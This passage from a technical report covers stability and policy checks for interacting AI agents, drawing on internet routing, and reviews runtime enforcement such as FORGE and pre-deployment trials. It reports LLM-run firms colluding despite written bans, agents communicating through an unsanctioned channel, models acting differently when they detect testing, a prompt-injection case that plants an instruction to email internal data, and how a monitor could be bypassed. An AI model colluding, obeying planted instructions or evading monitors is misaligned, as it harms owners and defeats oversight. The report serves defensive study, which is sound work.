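- It tells its customers about all its routes, but tells its peers and providers only about its own addresses and the routes it learned from customers.
- No network is its own indirect provider. If A is a customer of B, and B of C, then C cannot be a customer of A.

These conditions work because they let customer routes to each destination settle from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. A network receives these routes only from its customers, which pass on only their own addresses and routes from their own customers, and no network is its own indirect provider. A network that has a customer route will not replace it with a route through a peer or provider, so nothing higher in the hierarchy can disturb it.

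The remaining networks have no customer route and must use a peer or a provider. A peer offers them only its own addresses and its customer routes, which have already settled. Their providers' choices settle from the top of the hierarchy down. Each network therefore depends only on networks whose relevant choices have already settled, as in the delivery chain described earlier. The order in which the networks act affects how long this takes but not the result.

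BAD GADGET cannot arise under these conditions. Suppose network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 3 may prefer the route through network 2 to its direct customer route only if network 2 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, network 1 must be a customer of network 2, and network 3 a customer of network 1. Networks 1, 2 and 3 would then each be their own indirect provider, which the third condition forbids. The guarantee still holds if any network or link is lost, so it also rules out SURPRISE.

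The first condition usually suits operators, because a network does not have to pay its customers to carry traffic. It is also easy to implement. An operator could give customer routes preferences from 86 to 100 and all other routes preferences from 75 to 85, and rank routes freely within each range.

The conditions limit an operator's freedom to choose routes. For example, an operator cannot prefer a fast route through a peer to a slow one through a customer, even if the difference in speed matters more than the difference in price. Gao and Rexford show that a network can safely give peers and customers equal preference, but only if the peering agreements also fit into a hierarchy. Real relationships do not always fit, and Feamster notes that two networks may have different relationships in different regions. Not every network follows the conditions completely, so the conditions do not guarantee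 that the internet as a whole will settle on stable routes.

The third condition does require some coordination, because no operator can see the whole hierarchy. Gao and Rexford suggest a much simpler registry, in which each network lists its providers and keeps its preferences secret. A program can search the list for circles in time proportional to the number of networks and links, so this check is far easier than the questions Griffin and Wilfong studied. If the program finds a circle, the operators can check just the networks involved or agree to use shortest routes. The program could also infer the relationships from public routing data, with some errors.

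Operators are now starting to publish signed lists of their providers, called ASPA records, although these records are meant to help other networks reject invalid routes. Striffler reports in *The IRR Landscape* that fewer than 100 existed when he analysed the registries, using data from November 2025.

### What the registries contain now

The public registries have survived, but networks now use them mainly to decide which announcements to accept from their neighbours. *A First Look at Suspicious IRR Records* (Du, 2024) describes them as still the most widely used databases for routing security. Registration is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and Du notes that many internet providers are reluctant to register their policies because doing so could reveal sensitive business information.

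He et al. examined registry data from June 2023 for 78,701 networks and found that 53.2 per cent had declared no policy. Size did not predict how much a network declared. Among the largest networks, which carry traffic for much of the internet, five had declared no rules and four had declared thousands. Microsoft and Cloudflare had also declared none.

They then compared the declarations with 779 million routes that public monitoring stations had recorded. They could not check 40.4 per cent of the connections between networks because information was missing. The observed routes strictly matched the declared policies for 29.3 per cent of connections. Another 19 per cent did not match, but six common mistakes or habits could explain why.

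The most common problem, which affected 23,298 networks, was that no declared rule covered a route passing from a customer to its provider. Another was that more than half of the networks that carry traffic for others declared that they announced only their own addresses, when they probably meant to include their customers' addresses too. A checker that took these declarations literally would model the network incorrectly. Only 1.6 per cent of routes matched the declared policies at every step, and one missing entry along a route prevents a complete check.

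The program could interpret 99.99 per cent of the rules. It compared all the routes in less than three hours on one server, so computing power was not the obstacle. But He and colleagues tested only whether routes matched the declared policies, not whether routing under those policies would settle.

Striffler's figures concern simpler entries that state which network may announce a block of addresses. RADB, a large registry run independently of the organisations that allocate addresses, held about 1.2 million of these. About 400,000 conflicted with more reliable sources or with the routes in use. Another 500,000, approximately, duplicated official information or matched no route in use. Some of the entries that matched no route may be legitimate, since operators register backup routes in advance.

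Entries in the official registries had a median age of about five years, compared with seven and a half in the independent ones. TC, an independent registry used mainly in Latin America, was an exception. It enforces strict rules on its users, and its entries were about as recent as the official ones. Striffler also rates their accuracy highly, so independent registries can apparently hold good data if someone enforces rules.

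Registries have a problem with false entries as well as old ones. Du cites reports that attackers have registered false records to get round other networks' defences. More than 200,000 records for routes in use existed only in independent registries, and Striffler considers such records especially easy to override with a false entry. A checker for AI agents that accepted unsigned declarations would have the same weakness.

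### What carries over to AI agents

The routing experience suggests that organisations need a more direct reason to keep their declarations complete and accurate than the shared benefit of checking them. Some internet providers and exchange points build their filters from registry entries, so they accept routes only from networks that have registered. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly refuse any transaction that an agent's declaration does not cover. An owner whose declaration was out of date would soon lose business and have a reason to correct it.

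The check inside a single network also carries over well to AI agents, since a company can inspect all its own agents before it asks anyone else for information. Local rules may be the best option between companies, but they have to suit the way the agents work together. For example, when agents pass jobs between companies, no job can circulate forever if each agent may pass a job only to its own company's subcontractors and no company is its own indirect subcontractor. Companies can follow this rule without revealing how they choose among subcontractors.

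Many groups of agents have no such hierarchy. The energy buyers and suppliers described at the start of the report react to each other, so neither side's choices can settle before the other's. A network also usually saves money by preferring its customers' routes, so it has a reason to follow that rule, but a rule that works against the interests of an agent's owner has to be enforced.

The largest difference between routers and agents that run on language models is how closely they follow their policies. A router carries out its configuration exactly, even when the result is not what the operator wanted, so an operator can work out its choice from its configuration and the routes it has received. An agent that runs on a language model has to interpret its instructions, and may act differently in two situations that its declaration treats as the same.

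A router also has few options. For each destination, it can use one of the routes its neighbours currently offer, or none. With 50 neighbours that each offer one route, it has at most 51 choices. An AI agent that can write messages or run code has far more, including some that whoever wrote its declaration did not consider. Software outside the agent could restrict it to a short list of actions, which would make it more like a router, but the agent would then be less able to handle cases its owner had not foreseen.

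## Testing whether the agents behave as declared

A static check analyses declarations, so its result applies to the agents only if they behave as declared. An agent that runs on a language model may not, because the model can misread or ignore its instructions, and somebody can change the model or one of its tools. The declaration can also leave out a connection between agents, or the owner can declare something false.

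### Instructions that the model misreads or ignores

Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what an owner meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. Tests on customer-service tasks give an idea of its size. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an airline's written rules on matters such as bookings and refunds. They also translated the rules into logic and ran software that blocked any action breaking them.

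Each of the three models attempted 50 tasks four times. In 33 of the 150 model-task pairs, the software blocked at least one action, even though the model had the rules in its instructions. Some of these blocks could be due to a bad translation. But on those 33 pairs, the models succeeded 31 percentage points more often with the software than without it, so most of the blocks probably caught real mistakes.

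A model may also ignore a rule that gets in the way of its goal. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated a market in which two firms sold two products. A language model ran each firm, with instructions to make a profit. In every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The models could see the last 30 rounds and keep notes, but could not message each other.

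Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition. The researchers compared each run with the output expected from firms that do not coordinate. They classed a run as severe collusion if, for example, a firm was more than 2.5 times as specialised as in that benchmark. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
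|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | 45 (50%) |
| Written ban in both models' instructions | 40 (44.4%) |
| Monitoring with fines and suspensions | 5 (5.6%) |

The difference of five runs between the first two conditions could easily be chance. In the third condition, a program that used no language model looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and occasionally suspended it from the market. Apart from suspensions, it did not change the quantities the firms chose.

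Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with the condition *pS* ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 a round and one case in four leads to a penalty, the penalty has to cost at least $400. With a written ban alone, *p* is zero, so the ban works only if the model obeys it even when colluding would earn more. Even with penalties, the program stepped in during 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

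These results may not hold for every written rule. Dividing a market takes two firms, so an agent may find it harder to recognise in its own choices than a payment above a limit. The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may obey better. The monitoring program also used some of the same measures as the researchers' classification, so the firms may partly have learned to stay below the program's thresholds. Even so, an owner should not rely on instructions alone when declaring that an agent will forgo a profitable action.

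### Changes, omissions and false declarations

The same instruction can affect two models differently. In the market study, when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, the written ban reduced the average collusion score from 3.20 to 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4. When both ran on GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average covers only 15 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an owner who replaces an agent's model cannot assume that the old declaration still describes how the agent behaves.

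A change to a tool can have the same effect even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the hosting company starts reporting utilisation as a ten-minute average. The cost agent still removes a server when utilisation is below 0.45, but it now reacts to old information and may remove several servers before the average catches up.

A declaration can omit a channel that nobody knew about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned board. A checker that relied on the agents' declared isolation would have examined each one separately.

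The clearest evidence of false declarations comes from internet routing, where attackers registered false records to get round other networks' defences. An owner of AI agents could have a similar motive. For example, if a marketplace admitted only agents that retry a request at most three times, an owner could get an agent admitted by declaring that limit without applying it.

Owners can detect many unintentional departures from a declaration by testing one agent at a time. The cost agent's declaration says that it removes a server when the reading is below 0.45 and otherwise does nothing. The owner can give it hundreds of readings, many close to 0.45, and compare each action with the declaration. The readings should come in different orders and after different events, because a language model may respond to its earlier messages as well as to the number. This test finds misreadings and changes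 in behavior caused by a new model, but it cannot find a connection to another agent that nobody has thought of.

### Enforcing the declared rules while the agents run

Software outside an agent can block some departures from its declared behavior before they cause harm. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues convert company policy documents into code before deployment, and this code checks each action before the agent carries it out. Palumbo and colleagues built a similar system, FORGE (called PCAS in an earlier version of their paper), which also takes into account what led up to an action.

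FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The system works in four steps:

1. It records messages, tool calls and their results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that it may have influenced directly.
2. When an agent attempts an action, FORGE pauses it and collects facts about the action, the agent's identity and the earlier events that may have influenced it.
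3. A Datalog engine works out what follows from the facts and the rules. If a ban applies, FORGE blocks the action. If only a permission applies, it lets the action through, and if neither does, it follows a default that the owner has chosen.
4. After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to an outside address. It then opens a confidential file and tries to send the email. This rule blocks it:

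```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies action *a* if *a* sends something outside the company and may have been influenced by both untrusted and confidential material. Other rules pass the untrusted and confidential labels along the arrows in the graph, so the ban still applies if the material has gone through several agents. The rule doesn't block an email based only on public documents.

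Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on several systems. One is a group of agents that searches a US drug database for evidence of side effects and needs a supervisor's approval for each session. Another is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised accesses to the drug database in 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
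| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The 0.9 per cent includes attacks that the benchmark counts as successful even though FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without them, the figure is 0.2 per cent, and those cases concern the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not control in this test. In AgentDojo, the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with FORGE in place. On the customer-service tasks, blocking a mistake often helped the agent find the right action.

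FORGE guarantees that the agents never carry out an action its rules deny, but only if it intercepts every relevant action and records the facts correctly. An agent can bypass FORGE by opening a direct network connection outside the monitored software. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written, so FORGE doesn't correct a mistranslated rule.

Enforcement of this kind cannot make an agent perform a duty. If the payment agent does nothing for 24 hours, the software has no action to block, and a timer like the one Joshi and colleagues use can only report the missed deadline. The software could make the payment itself, but it would then have to determine the amount, the recipient and any exceptions, which is the agent's job.

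Blocking cannot in general make agents settle either. Palumbo and colleagues connect their system to earlier research on safety properties, which a monitor can enforce because each violation happens at a particular moment and the monitor can step in just before it. Endless oscillation has no such moment, because the agents might still settle after any number of changes. With the original server thresholds, for example, every addition and removal is permitted, and the only fault is that they repeat forever.

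The owner could limit the agents to six changes an hour. This would slow the cycle, but it might also stop the speed agent from adding servers when visitors arrive, leaving the pool too small. Enforcing thresholds of 0.45 and 0.70 works better. The static check showed that with these thresholds the agents cannot cycle under a steady load, as long as the pool never drops below two servers. Enforcement then ensures that the agents keep to the thresholds that were checked.

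Agents also react to being blocked. In the drug-database test, blocked agents requested approval and tried again, which helped raise the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. An agent that kept retrying without getting approval might never finish. A check for convergence should therefore treat the enforcement software as another participant.

### Conflicts between control programs in a radio network

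*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a check before deployment with a diagnosis afterwards. Open RAN is a way of building mobile networks that lets programs from different companies control the radio equipment. Small control apps adjust settings such as transmitter capacity. A higher layer of software chooses which apps to run for each of the network operator's requests, such as keeping a video user's download speed above 28 megabits per second (Mb/s).

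Each app declares the settings it changes and the measurements it affects. The aim is to accept as many new requests as possible while still meeting every target of the requests already running. Li and colleagues distinguish five mechanisms by which a target can fail:

| Mechanism | How it arises | Example | Screening before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict | Two apps change the same setting | Two apps set the capacity of the same computing servers | Looks for shared settings |
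| Indirect conflict | Apps change different settings that affect the same or linked measurements | One app switches transmitters to sleep while another tries to raise download speeds | Looks for overlaps and known links |
| Implicit conflict | Nothing in the declarations overlaps, but the apps still interfere | One app's regular update erases another's setting | Notes the risk |
| Policy conflict | One running app serves two requests and cannot satisfy both | Two requests for reliable delivery share an app that sends packets twice | Notes the risk |
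| Objective incompatibility | No choice of apps can meet both targets | One request limits a device to about 2 Mb/s and another guarantees it 3 | Rejects clear contradictions |

A language model does the screening. It lists apps that could meet each target, compares them with one another and with the apps already running, and then decides which requests to accept and which apps to assign. It does not exclude apps because of a possible implicit or policy conflict, since the declarations alone cannot show whether one will occur.

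After deployment, an ordinary program measures every target over two minutes. If any target is missed, the language model is used again, this time to diagnose the failure. It looks for apps whose settings, declared effects or timing could explain the missed targets, then identifies the likely mechanism. From the second attempt onwards, it also looks for patterns across attempts, such as an app that is repeatedly suspected. The screening uses this diagnosis in the next attempt, and there are at most ten attempts.

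Li and colleagues tested the system in a simulated network with 300 mobile users, 17 apps and ten cases. The cases contained 29 new requests, six of them impossible to meet by design. The researchers compared it with three earlier methods, OREO, PACIFISTA and Causal-SHAP, which decide once before deployment. The figures for the new system are averages over five runs:

| Method | Cases with all targets met, out of 10 | New requests accepted | Attempts per case |
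|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B with diagnosis | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B without diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.28 |
| GPT-OSS 120B without step-by-step guidance | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.90 |
| Qwen 72B with diagnosis | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.88 |
| Qwen 72B without diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Causal-SHAP | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, strict setting | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, lenient setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
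| OREO | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues report 28.6 per cent more compliant cases than the earlier methods and more than 15 times as many accepted requests, but the two figures use different baselines. The first compares 9.0 cases with Causal-SHAP's 7, and the second compares 15.4 requests with the single request that OREO or the lenient version of PACIFISTA accepted. Causal-SHAP did well on compliance by refusing every new request. The earlier methods also ran only once and had a single attempt at each case, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of retrying.

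Diagnosis helped the weaker model most, quadrupling the number of requests accepted with Qwen. But it works by learning from failed deployments, which are harmless in a simulation but could give customers of a working network poor service for at least the two minutes it takes to measure a failure.

The researchers also ran five cases on a real 5G cell with two commercial modems. In one, an existing app was holding a modem at about 2 Mb/s by adjusting its share of the radio band every three seconds. A new request set a maximum of 4 for the modem's coding level, which determines how densely the signal carries data. The two apps declared different settings and measurements, so the screening passed them.

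The coding level stayed at 9. Both apps wrote to the same control object in the radio software, and each regular update from the first app erased the second app's limit. When the second app ran alone, the level fell to 4 as intended. The system tried another app, which also failed, and then refused the new request. The existing request met its target throughout.

A static check could have found this fault if the declarations had named the shared object and recorded that each app's updates overwrite the other's changes. The system does not add this information itself, and it discards its record of failed attempts after each decision. The operator should therefore correct the declarations after such a failure, or the next screening may pass the same pair of apps.

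In another test on the real cell, the system accepted a limit on the second modem's coding level. As a side effect, the modem's download speed fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Mb/s. The test still counted as a success because every target was met and nobody had set a minimum speed for that modem.

### Joint trials with real agents and stand-ins

A joint trial could find both problems before customers notice them, if testers measure more than the declared targets. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents, with their tools and data, in the configuration planned for deployment and letting them interact over many rounds. Individual question-and-answer tests tend to miss failures that build up over time. When testers introduce a fault, they should measure whether the system contains it, recovers from it or makes it worse.

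Reid and colleagues also admit that there are no established standards for such trials, that long trials with many agents are expensive, and that agents may adapt to one another differently after deployment.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues are more sceptical of tests before deployment in general and favour enforcement while agents run. They cite research showing that models can behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic data and delays, but they can't be sure that a model won't recognise it.

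Despite these weaknesses, trials are worth adding to a static check, but they should not replace it. If the two file agents act at random times, almost every trial will end with matching formats, while a static check immediately finds the schedule on which they swap formats forever. But a trial could reveal that one agent sometimes saves files in a third format missing from its declaration.

When another organisation will not provide its agent, testers need a stand-in. The simplest is a program that follows the other side's declaration, but testers should also include the least convenient behaviour the declaration permits. If a bank promises only to answer each payment within a minute, one stand-in should reject every payment and another should always wait 59 seconds. Stand-ins that use a language model should not always use the same one as the tester's own agent, because agents with the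 same model can overlook the same problems. But mixing models does not guarantee different behaviour. In the market study, firms using different models colluded about as much as firms using the same one.

A shared test environment avoids most of this guesswork, because each organisation connects its real agent to a common copy of the marketplace. No organisation has to share its instructions or code, although participants can infer some of each other's rules from repeated trials. The operator should reset all balances and records between runs and keep the environment disconnected from real accounts.

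Anyone who will approve the agents' actions after deployment should take part in the trial. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known faults and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. Language models that grade the results need similar scrutiny, since they may make the same mistakes as the agents. Where possible, an ordinary program should decide whether a run failed, as in the radio study.

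### What a clean trial proves

Suppose testers run a joint trial 300 times and see no failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is about 4.9 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

If *n* runs pass without a violation, the violation rate is roughly below 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. FORGE had no unauthorised accesses in 15 runs, but that result alone is compatible with violations in up to 18 per cent of runs. The better reason to trust it is that the software intercepts the requests.

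The limit applies only to the conditions in the trial. If the testers ran ten situations 30 times each, they have good evidence about those ten. But if the situation alone determines whether the agents fail, the testers have only ten independent observations, and up to 26 per cent of all situations could still cause a failure. It is usually better to choose 300 different situations that resemble the expected work, run each once, and test rare but dangerous ones separately.

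The testers also have to define failure in advance. No finite trial can show that agents would oscillate forever, so the testers might count a run as failed if the server pool is still changing an hour after the load becomes steady. If they change an agent after a failure, they should restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues followed this rule. They chose their fines in preliminary runs, then kept them unchanged while collecting new runs for the reported results.

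### Deciding whether to deploy

Whether a failure rate below 1 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. If the agents handle 1,000 orders a day, that rate means up to about ten failures a day. A shop may accept that if its staff can correct a wrong order in a few minutes, but a hospital could not accept it for drug doses. If the evidence is not strong enough, the owner can restrict the agents to cases where mistakes are easy to reverse. Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, who gets more responsibility as evidence of good work builds up.

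Whoever makes the decision needs a record of what the check covered. For the two server agents, it could look like this:

```
versions:      both declarations, prompts, models and tools, by number
static check:  no rule conflict; the pool settles
assumes:       steady load; at least 2 servers; both agents read the
               same utilisation; changes complete within 1 minute
not covered:   other programs that add or remove servers
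single tests:  2,000 readings; 3 actions differed from the declaration
joint trial:   300 runs, each with a different change in load;
               the pool settled within 1 hour every time
enforcement:   blocks removals at 0.45 or above, additions at 0.70 or below
owner:         head of hosting, who can stop both agents
expires:       31 January 2027
```

The record should describe each departure, because the number of departures is not enough to judge the risk. If the cost agent tried to remove a server at 0.50, the enforcement would have blocked it, but it would not have helped if the speed agent failed to add a server at 0.90. The record should also include whether every search finished and any limits on the searches, such as the maximum number of messages.

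Some changes make part of the record out of date:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or edited instructions | Single-agent tests and the joint trial, plus the static check if the declaration no longer fits |
| New rule, threshold or enforcement limit | Everything for the agents it can affect |
| Tool with a different effect or delay | Everything for the agents that use it or depend on its results |
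| New agent, shared resource or channel | The static check for the newly connected group, tests of any new agent, and the joint trial |
| Another organisation replaces its agent | The joint trial, plus the static check if its declaration has changed |
| Load or other conditions outside the recorded range | The static check if an assumption no longer holds, and the joint trial |
| Incident that reveals a missing dependency | Everything for the affected group, after correcting the declarations |

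The owner may not hear about every change, especially if a supplier runs the model or the whole agent. The contract should require notice of updates and, where possible, let the owner stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed its tests. Running a short set of single-agent tests every day can catch unannounced changes. If the cost agent starts removing servers at 0.50 in these tests, the owner should stop relying on the old record until the cause is clear.
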